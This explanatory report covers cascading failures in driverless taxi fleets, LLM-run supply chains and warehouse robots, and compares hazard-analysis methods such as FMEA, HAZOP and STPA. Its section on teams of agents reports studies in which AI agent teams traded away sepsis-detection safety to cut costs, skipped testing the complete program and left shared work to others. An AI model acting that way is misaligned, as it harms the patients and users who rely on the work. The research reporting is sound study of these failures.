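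This was mainly a system failure. A car that stopped to ask for confirmation was following its design, and the operators could presumably have answered a few such requests quickly. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the company's management of its operations had failed, not the cars' software. The fallback design also contributed, because a car waiting for help in a traffic lane blocks other people. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot finish a trip, needs a minimum standard.

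During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park, then return to their depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts and make them cross dark traffic signals more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had trained hotline staff, set priorities for urgent problems and improved its staffing for large incidents.

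Reducing the number of requests shortens the backlog more than adding operators does. In the earlier illustration, 10 percent more operators would cut the backlog from 50 minutes to 37. If only one car in ten asked for help, the backlog would clear in 5 minutes. However, each confirmation was also a safety check. Waymo has not said how often operators stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the update removed.

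Waymo would not say at the hearing how many extra staff it had hired for surges, or commit to connecting its cars to the city's notices to avoid emergency scenes. From July 2026, a state law required operators of driverless cars to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

### Two fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from another operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, suddenly stopped in Wuhan, China, according to traffic police cited in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic.

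The cause was still unclear when the article appeared nine days later, but the timing suggests that it was something the cars shared. If each of 1,000 cars broke down independently once a month, most ten-minute periods would have no breakdowns, and a hundred in one evening would be practically impossible. A failed server, a lost network connection or a bad update could each explain the stoppage, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

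On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco got stuck because they shared a road with a large crowd. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that dozens stalled in traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge and that crews towed several that had run out of charge. One resident sat in traffic for two hours. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, described cars that ran out of charge while idling and then blocked the road.

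Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That is a fair explanation of how the jam began, since a crowd that size also delays human drivers. But cars that ran out of charge could then have lengthened the jam and drained the batteries of the cars behind them. Software that helps cars cross intersections where the traffic signals have lost power would not have prevented this.

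### How one stopped vehicle stops others

A simple model describes such chains. Suppose that each stopped vehicle causes r others to stop, on average, and that each of those does the same. One initial stop then leads to r further stops, then r², then r³. If r is less than 1, the expected total, including the first vehicle, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The next table also gives the chance that the first vehicle stops no others, assuming that the number of vehicles each one stops follows a Poisson distribution with mean r.

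| r | Average number of stopped vehicles | Chance that only the first one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Small changes in r have large effects when r is near 1. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a vehicle to the average chain, while an increase from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. If r reaches 1 or more, a chain can continue until no vehicles are left to stop, but it can also end early, for example if the first vehicle stops no others. At an r of 1.1, about 18 percent of chains would grow without limit in an endless fleet.

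Managers may not notice that the fleet is approaching this point. As r rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the average chain becomes 20 times as long, but the share of incidents involving a single vehicle falls only from 45 to 37 percent. Most days would look much the same, because the increase in average length comes from rare, very long chains.

In a warehouse, r depends on traffic because a stopped robot affects only the robots that need to pass it. If r is 0.9 and the company adds 10 percent more robots to the same aisles, r could rise to 0.99. The formula would then give an average chain longer than the 40 or so robots in the zone, so it would no longer apply, but one flat battery could plausibly stop most of the zone. Delays inside each robot can also grow in a crowded zone, which would leave even less slack.

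The model fits the July 4 jam better than the power cut. On July 4, stopped cars could cause others to stop, although nobody has published the data needed to estimate r. The power cut affected many cars at once, so it would have caused a large stoppage even if no car had blocked another. A company therefore has to consider both how many vehicles one event can stop directly and how many more those vehicles will stop.

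### The bullwhip effect

Supply chains spread disturbances through orders. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in what customers buy cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks' stock, and customers buy 100 boxes a week. Sales then rise to 110 a week. The shop orders 110 boxes to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock to the new two-week level, for a total of 130. The wholesaler sees demand jump from 100 to 130 and applies the same rule. This example ignores delivery delays.

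| | Before | First week at 110 | Second week at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 370 | 0 |

A 10 percent rise in sales makes the factory almost quadruple production and then stop it, even though each company in the supply chain follows a reasonable rule. Delays in real deliveries tend to prolong the swings because companies keep ordering before earlier orders arrive.

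*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises research on the causes of the bullwhip effect. Hau Lee and colleagues identified four: forecasting from recent orders, ordering in batches, rationing during shortages and changing prices. In laboratory experiments, John Sterman showed that people also fail to count goods they have ordered but not yet received. Croson and Donohue later removed all four causes from the experiment, and the swings in orders remained. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts their further finding that letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

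### Language models that manage inventory

The standard experiment is the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. The aim is to minimise the total cost of unsold stock and late deliveries. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each role to a language model. They ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students.

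Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower than the student teams, and the much smaller Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 percent lower. But the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next, even with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
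| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The differences between runs grew over time and from the retailer up to the factory. They persisted even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models themselves were creating the instability. A small difference in one early order changes the stock levels that every later decision depends on.

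Long and colleagues tried several remedies. A fixed budget, which prevented panic orders, cut costs by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini and 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 18 and 25 percent respectively. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it made the more advanced models do worse than with the current figure alone. Choosing the most common answer from 10 or even 100 samples of the same model did not make orders more stable, because the samples shared a poor strategy.

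Training was the most effective remedy. The team trained Qwen-3 4B on many simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs and pooling the experience of all four roles in one model. When each company trained its own model on its own costs, extreme orders remained. This is a problem for real supply chains, where competing companies may be unwilling to share the data needed for pooled training. Using one model throughout the chain would also create a new shared dependency, since any weakness in it would affect all four companies.

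The instability also appears in models newer than those of 2025. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small ones in a similar chain over 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. A standard textbook ordering rule produced ratios of 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier, so the models were not always worse. Two of the models placed no order in 39 to 60 percent of decisions and then ordered in large batches, although the game gave them no financial reason to do so.

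Amar then repeated some games with the same demand and settings. In one game, the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. Three games per condition were therefore too few to show how the fire affected a particular model. A company that tested an ordering agent only a few times could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The tests also had a shared dependency themselves. One model's account allowed only 20 requests a minute, and requests beyond the limit failed. The game recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing. If real companies' ordering agents shared an overloaded cloud service and handled failures the same way, several might stop ordering at once and later place large orders to catch up.

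Shared information can synchronise companies too. Joo and colleagues simulated a four-company supply chain that imports goods through a port, with language models placing the orders. As a typhoon approached, all four companies received a warning that the port had a 50 percent chance of closing, later updated to 70 or 30 percent. The importer would lose 12 units of supply in a three-day closure, so a simple rule would add 6 units to its stock to cover the expected loss. The language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed such a rule. Most models also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port did not supply directly.

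On average, the warning raised costs in every chain run by a language model, significantly for two of the four models, but slightly lowered costs under the best conventional rule. The comparison used only ten patterns of customer demand, but it shows that accurate information can make a chain less stable if every company overreacts to it. The benefit of sharing customer demand in the Beer Game is therefore hard to generalise.

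### An outage at a shared software supplier

Companies that do not trade with one another may still depend on the same supplier. In November 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted services that the US company Blue Yonder hosted for its customers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost access to its warehouse management system for fresh food and had to use backup processes. In North America, the attack disrupted the software that Starbucks used to schedule staff and record their hours, so managers had to keep track by hand.

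AI did not cause this outage, and the warehouses had no faults. An inspection of one Morrisons warehouse could have confirmed that its equipment worked without revealing that a coffee chain on another continent depended on the same supplier. The manual alternatives limited the damage. A storage grid that only robots can enter would offer fewer alternatives, because staff could not walk in and collect the goods.

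### Separate agents that share a resource

As companies and individuals begin to use AI agents, the agents will increasingly compete for the same resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams that had a separate agent for each user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. No user had a malicious goal, but the resource could not satisfy everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

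| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of completed changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts arriving in pieces | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

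In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Communication helped in that setting, but at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another, although they could still read shared notes.

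Different settings needed different remedies. A team leader helped with the computing budget but not with group orders, where agents often completed the purchase before reading a message that would have changed it. With a software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without the check. Clearer instructions let the clinic teams outperform the single agent.

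Warehouses have similar shared resources, such as chargers, dock doors and narrow aisles. The results support giving one fleet manager control of them, which a company can do inside its own building, but every robot then depends on that fleet manager. At a port or on a public road, where vehicles belong to different companies, nobody may have the authority to coordinate them all, so the results for separate agents are more relevant.

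The study does not show how often such conflicts would cause injuries. Its agents exchanged written messages and lost time, money or appointments, whereas robots must avoid one another within fractions of a second and usually rely on specialised planning software. The study is stronger evidence that uncoordinated fleets would waste capacity and neglect urgent jobs than that they would collide.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

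Agents can also neglect safety when they all work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no solution could do both.

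Teams of agents tended to give up more safety than single agents to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the differences were about 1 and 5 points. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points. How a model performs on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

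Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average difference on the sepsis task from 24 to 4 points. This evidence is suggestive, but another AI model judged the behaviours from the agents' records, and the explanation fitted the news task less well.

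Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. All the teams used Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

The findings apply most directly to AI agents that write a fleet's software. Suppose one agent corrects the perception component's distance estimates while another maintains the planner, which still compensates for the old error. Both components could pass their own tests, and neither agent would have been told to check whether the complete robot stops in time. An agent responsible for the whole robot might run that test in simulation, but the simulation could miss worn brakes or a wet floor, so someone would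 still have to test a real robot.

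## Finding interaction hazards before operation

A test can only cover situations that somebody thought to include, so engineers also look for hazards by analysing the design, ideally while it is still easy to change. Because the most widely used methods start from a failed part, they offer little help with accidents in which every part works.

### Methods that start from a failure

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes the two most common methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. They then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 to 10.

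| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt covers the lidar window | Perception component misses a person | 9 | 5 | 6 | 270 |
| Brakes wear out | Robot stops late | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Wireless link drops | Robot receives no new jobs | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts at the top with an unwanted event, such as a robot not stopping for a person, and works down to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. In a simple tree, the robot does not stop if its brakes fail, OR if the planner does not detect the person AND the safety scanner fails. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile.

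The smallest combinations that cause the event are called minimal cut sets. This tree has two: the brakes alone, and the planner together with the scanner. The first shows at once that the design breaches the single-failure criterion. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 demands, and the planner and scanner fail with the earlier illustrative probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the chance that the robot does not stop is about:

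0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0011

The multiplication again assumes that the planner and the scanner fail independently.

Neither method has an obvious place for a robot that briefly blocks another robot's view. An FMEA of both robots would show no faulty parts. An analyst could add "another robot blocks the lidar" to the fault tree, but nothing in the method prompts them to think of it.

Leveson's handbook gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The cars, devices and ferries all worked as designed, but the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars could not leave until enough tow trucks arrived.

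### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson based on her accident model, which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts start from the outcomes they want to prevent and ask which commands could lead to them. The warehouse robot in the running example comes from an STPA that Negri presented in March 2026.

The first step is to define losses and hazards. Negri lists three losses: an injured or dead worker, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. Each hazard is a state of the whole robot that could lead to at least one of these losses. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out.

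| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touches a worker or comes very close | Injury or death | Stay further from every person than the braking distance |
| The robot moves fast near people | Injury or death | Keep to the speed limits near people |
| The robot is in a restricted zone or cannot move | All three | Stay out of restricted zones and remain able to move |

The hazard descriptions do not include sensors, brakes or software. Leveson's handbook advises against naming components at this stage because analysts who begin with "brake failure" may overlook other reasons a robot might not stop.

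The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what commands each part of the system. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Negri puts the human supervisor at the top, the physical robot at the bottom, and the perception component, path planner, motion controller and stop function in between.

The drawing alone revealed several gaps that an engineer inspecting each component separately could easily miss. Nothing assesses risk between the perception component and the motion controller. No part detects when sensor data stop resembling the training data, and the robot does not confirm that it has received a safety command.

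However, control structures do not usually show physical relationships, as Leveson's handbook acknowledges. Two robots that never exchange a command have no arrow between them in the diagram, even though one can block the other's lidar, so analysts have to think of such interactions themselves.

### Nine unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: a necessary command is missing, a command is harmful in the circumstances, a command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or a command lasts too long or ends too soon. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions.

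| | Component | Unsafe control action | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motion controller | Gives no stop command | A person is within braking distance but missing from the local model |
| 2 | Motion controller | Gives the stop command too late | A person is within braking distance and an overloaded fleet delays perception by 150 milliseconds |
| 3 | Motion controller | Keeps the robot stopped too long | Nobody is there, but perception has misclassified an object |
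| 4 | Motion controller | Lets the robot move again too soon | A person is still 0.8 metres away |
| 5 | Motion controller | Does not slow the robot | A person is within 2 metres |
| 6 | Motion controller | Slows the robot only to 1.5 metres per second | A person is within 2 metres, where the limit is 1 metre per second |
| 7 | Path planner | Does not change the route | An out-of-date map leads into a restricted zone |
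| 8 | Perception component | Updates the local model too late | The robot's estimate of its own position is wrong by more than 0.2 metres |
| 9 | Perception component | Supplies a wrong local model with high confidence | The sensor data are unlike the training data |

The last two are information that the perception component passes on, not commands. According to Leveson's handbook, confusing information with commands usually has little effect on the results, because the next step also examines faulty feedback.

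### Three scenarios without a broken part

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen. Negri presents nine causal scenarios. Some involve ordinary faults, such as the slowly degrading lidar described earlier, but in three of them robots can endanger people even though all their parts work.

In the simplest case, a second robot passes and blocks the first robot's lidar for 67 milliseconds, or two scans. A person steps into the hidden area but is missing from the local model. The robot wrongly treats the area it cannot see as empty, so its motion controller gives no stop command. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels about 13 centimetres during the blockage. With the illustrative brakes used earlier, a robot that needed its full 1.2 metres to stop would reach the person at about 0.7 metres per second.

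In the earlier scenario of a fleet that outgrows its design, the system has 50 robots instead of 20, and its latency, the delay between sensing and responding, rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot travels about 0.3 metres further during the extra 158 milliseconds. Negri attributes the added latency to interactions across the fleet but does not explain the mechanism. Each robot does its safety calculations on board, so the cause could be the larger number of moving objects each one must track.

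Fifty robots would exceed Negri's limit of 40 per zone, so enforcing the limit would prevent this scenario. But the limit may be too high. If latency rose in a straight line between the two figures, it would pass 100 milliseconds at about 35 robots. It would pass that point with more robots if it rose slowly at first and then steeply, as waiting times do in a queue. Engineers would have to measure latency at several fleet sizes to find out where it passes 100 milliseconds.

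Crowding around a single robot can have a similar effect, as in the earlier scenario where 15 people and 8 robots raise latency to 116 milliseconds. Negri's limit of 100 milliseconds allows exceptions of up to 150 milliseconds in 5 percent of cases. One response of 116 milliseconds would be acceptable, but a robot that often worked in such crowds would break the rule.

Adding up the allowances might have revealed this problem. If every component stays within its allowance and the total delay is still 116 milliseconds, either the allowances add up to at least 116 milliseconds or some of the delay arises between components, where no allowance covers it. The figures below illustrate the first possibility.

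| Stage | Allowance | Delay in a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 35 ms | 33 ms |
| Perception component | 50 ms | 46 ms |
| Path planner | 30 ms | 25 ms |
| Motion controller | 15 ms | 12 ms |
| Total | 130 ms | 116 ms |

Negri links this scenario to the restricted-zone constraint, although a late stop more obviously risks violating the braking-distance constraint. Such slips matter because engineers use these links to decide what to recheck after a change.

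### Requirements and a supervising layer

The scenarios led to eight requirements, each with a measurable target. Two are the limit on stopping time and the 98 percent detection target described earlier, and the table lists the other six.

| Problem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensor data become unfamiliar, or a sensor degrades | The robot slows to 0.5 metres per second or less within 2 seconds |
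| One type of sensor fails | The robot still detects people in at least 99 percent of test scenarios |
| An intervention does not work or creates a new hazard | At least 95 percent of interventions work, and fewer than 2 percent create a new hazard |
| Radio interference blocks a stop command | The robot acknowledges the command within 10 milliseconds, or the sender repeats it up to three times |
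| The robot loses track of its own position | The error stays below 0.2 metres in 99 percent of cases |
| Perception gets worse without anyone noticing | The human supervisor sees performance in real time, and staff investigate a decline of more than 5 percent within 24 hours |

To meet these six, Negri proposes a Runtime Safety Supervisor, a new layer between the human supervisor and the robot's navigation software. A monitor checks latency and sensor health and checks for unfamiliar data, a predictor estimates what will happen next, and a decision engine chooses a response, from a lower speed to an emergency stop.

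Graded responses suit the latency problem. If latency rose from 100 to 180 milliseconds, slowing the robot from 2 to about 1.86 metres per second would keep its stopping distance at 1.2 metres, assuming the same illustrative brakes. The supervising layer relies on the robot's own sensors, so it could not detect a person behind another passing robot, but it could slow the robot whenever something blocked their view.

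Some details of the proposal need more work. The detection target is stricter when one sensor has failed than when both work. Repeating a stop command does not help if the interference outlasts the repeats, so the robot must also stop when it receives no signal. Negri says the original design meets the 100-millisecond limit because the motion controller has dedicated hardware, but the complete robot exceeds that limit in two of the scenarios.

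The framework was still a proposal in March 2026. Negri planned to simulate more than 10,000 scenarios, then run a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month field validation with 120. Neither the pilot nor the field validation had a date. The claim that the new design satisfies all eight requirements is therefore a prediction. The 10-robot pilot could not confirm it for the overload scenario, which involves 50 robots.

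### Guide words, simulation and fault injection

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each element of a design. If the element is a command for a robot to slow to 1 metre per second, "late" suggests that the robot slows only after reaching the person, and "less" suggests that it slows only to 1.5 metres per second. The second failure is also on Negri's list.

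In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) tried HAZOP and STPA on a planned fleet of driverless carriers that would share a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Two researchers used HAZOP and three used STPA. The two teams took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios, partly because both methods prompt analysts to consider timing and order. The teams had exchanged some ideas at the start, which may also have made their results more alike.

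HAZOP differed from STPA mainly in that it looks for departures from the intended design and assumes the design itself is safe. It would therefore help less with a robot that is designed to treat hidden areas as empty. STPA covers such cases, but using it required a much deeper understanding of the method.

Simulation can reveal interactions that nobody listed if the model includes their causes. For example, in random simulated traffic, one robot will eventually move between a person and another robot's lidar. But if the simulated lidar passes through robots, the person stays visible and no number of runs will reveal the hazard.

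The number of possible situations also limits what testing can find. If ten conditions, such as lighting, load and the number of people, have four settings each, there are more than a million combinations. Running 10,000 scenarios would cover at most 1 percent of them. If those scenarios were a random sample and none ended badly, engineers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all scenarios would end badly. However, those that did could all involve the same dangerous combination of settings.

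In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and check how the system responds. Negri plans to use it to test whether the robot slows down within 2 seconds when a sensor degrades or the data become unfamiliar, and to measure stopping time with hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real control hardware to a simulated environment. Fault injection reveals safeguards that do not work, but a team that injects only component failures will miss the same hazards that an FMEA misses. Adding 80 milliseconds of delay to a robot with no faults would test the crowding scenario better.

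| Method | What it finds | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA and fault trees | Broken parts and dangerous combinations of them | A detailed description of the design | Harmful interactions between working parts |
| HAZOP | Departures from the intended design | Several experts' time and a skilled leader | Designs that are unsafe even when they work as intended |
| STPA | Missing, harmful or badly timed commands | Time and training in the method | Physical interactions that the diagram leaves out |
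| Simulation | Dangerous combinations of conditions | Building a realistic model | Anything absent from the model |
| Fault injection | Safeguards that do not respond properly | Test equipment and a separate test for each fault | Hazards that arise without a fault |

### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson's handbook claims that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this. The published evidence favours STPA, but less strongly than the handbook claims.

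In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner asked 21 students in three groups to identify software safety requirements. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
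| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The three figures for the first measure add up to 100 percent, so they only show how much each method contributed to the combined list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", which normally means the share of real problems that a method finds. The range of requirement types is better evidence for STPA, although STPA's lead over FMEA is modest. STPA also took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. However, students new to the method may be slower than experienced analysts.

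Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project in which about 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems. The experts found flaws that independent teams using standard methods had missed. They also compared their results with operational problems they had not known about beforehand.

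Most of the experts believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods. They made that judgement after the crashes, which makes it less persuasive. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral evaluator. The project did not cover a full aircraft certification, and the FAA still lacked specific criteria for reviewing STPAs submitted by manufacturers.

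The effort a hazard analysis takes depends on the size of the system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service, which took two engineers five months of part-time work. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would make the analysis worth the effort, although an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

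Other comparisons had mixed results. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA was the best method for covering the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots found STPA preferable to bow-tie analysis, which maps the causes and consequences of one event, but still recommended using both. A study of automatic braking in cars found advantages and disadvantages in every method tested.

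Engineers can also adapt older methods to interactions. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look for failure modes in the exchanges between people and AI instead of in parts. In their hypothetical example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation changes too often or takes too long to understand, the controller might ignore it or follow it blindly. Engineers could use the same approach in a warehouse to examine what happens when the human supervisor receives a recommendation from the fleet manager.

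### Applications to other AI systems

Negri is one of several researchers who have used STPA for machines that rely on AI. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, by Berger, Buysse and colleagues, applies it to three factory scenarios with different numbers of mobile robots. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) analyses driverless fleets at city intersections when infrastructure fails, as it did in the San Francisco power cut. Researchers have also tried STPA on the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

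Learned controllers make the last step harder. An analyst can look for the rule behind a conventional controller's command, but a neural network has no such rule to inspect. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers that learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Analysts can still specify that a warehouse robot must stop for a crouching person, and then test whether it does, without knowing how the network recognises one.

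The method can also be too complex for the people who know the system best. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms used by public bodies, participants helped only to map the system, and the researchers used their input in the full analysis. A warehouse company could similarly ask pickers where robots surprise them without first teaching them the terminology.

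### Analysts, completeness and long lists

STPA results depend on who carries out the analysis. Even when the same analysts repeat it on the same system, their two sets of results agree only weakly to moderately. This variation also makes it hard to compare methods. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme found that STPA came closest to a benchmark among four methods, but a different person used each method, so the analysts may account for the difference. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in the older, conventional methods of hazard analysis used for cars and aircraft.

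Analysts also have no accepted way to tell when an analysis is complete. Leveson's handbook calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies to the categories, not to the entries an analyst puts in them. Negri's list has entries for nine of the 20 possible combinations of its five commands or updates with the four types. Some of the other 11 may not apply, but the list omits, for example, a new route that sends a robot towards a picker.

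*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps. Two teams can also work separately and compare their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams found 36 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered.

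This estimate is probably too low, because both teams would tend to miss the same hard-to-find hazards, just as two detectors tend to miss the same half-hidden worker.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Suppose passing robots block a robot's lidar ten times an hour for 67 milliseconds each. Its view is blocked about 0.02 percent of the time, so few of the people who step in front of it would do so during a blockage. The share could be higher because people and robots gather at the same junctions. An overloaded fleet can delay every stop for hours. STPA lists both scenarios without showing which is likely to injure more people.

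Long lists are hard to manage without probabilities. If a warehouse system had 30 commands and analysts found, for each command, three unsafe contexts for each of the four types, they would have 360 unsafe control actions. Five causes for each would make 1,800 scenarios. HAZOP has a similar problem. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that a version of HAZOP for software models generates large numbers of possible deviations.

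Analysts therefore have to choose which scenarios to pursue. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, the team prioritised scenarios that interested the local department because they resembled recent experience or suggested a gap in its safeguards, and acknowledged that this was subjective. Ranking by severity would help little in the warehouse, because eight of Negri's nine unsafe control actions could lead to an injury or death. To decide what to fix first, engineers need at least rough estimates of frequency from simulations, traffic records or near misses.

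## Loosening the coupling by design

No analysis finds every harmful interaction, so designers also limit how far a disturbance can spread. Most of their methods add slack between parts, which takes space, time or money. Companies that optimise a warehouse for expected conditions tend to remove this slack, which can leave the warehouse fragile in unexpected conditions, as the theory of highly optimised tolerance describes.

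### Buffers and density limits

A buffer is a reserve of goods, time or space that absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the next part of the system. If ten loaded carts wait at a packing station that handles one a minute, the packers can keep working through a robot stoppage of up to ten minutes. However, the buffer takes up floor space for ten carts and adds ten minutes to every order.

The gap between two robots is also a buffer. With the illustrative brakes used earlier, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs a gap of only 0.2 metres if the robot in front brakes equally hard, because both travel the same distance while braking. If the robot in front stops instantly, for instance by hitting a rack, the gap must be 1.2 metres. The table shows how many robots, each 1 metre long, could pass along a full aisle.

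| Speed | Gap | What the gap allows for | Robots per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.2 m | The robot in front brakes normally | 100 |
| 2 m/s | 1.2 m | The robot in front stops dead | 55 |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | The robot in front stops dead | 44 |

The longer gap reduces the aisle's capacity by almost half. A fleet manager can enforce the gap by limiting the number of robots in each aisle, which would also reduce the processing delays that Negri describes in crowded zones.

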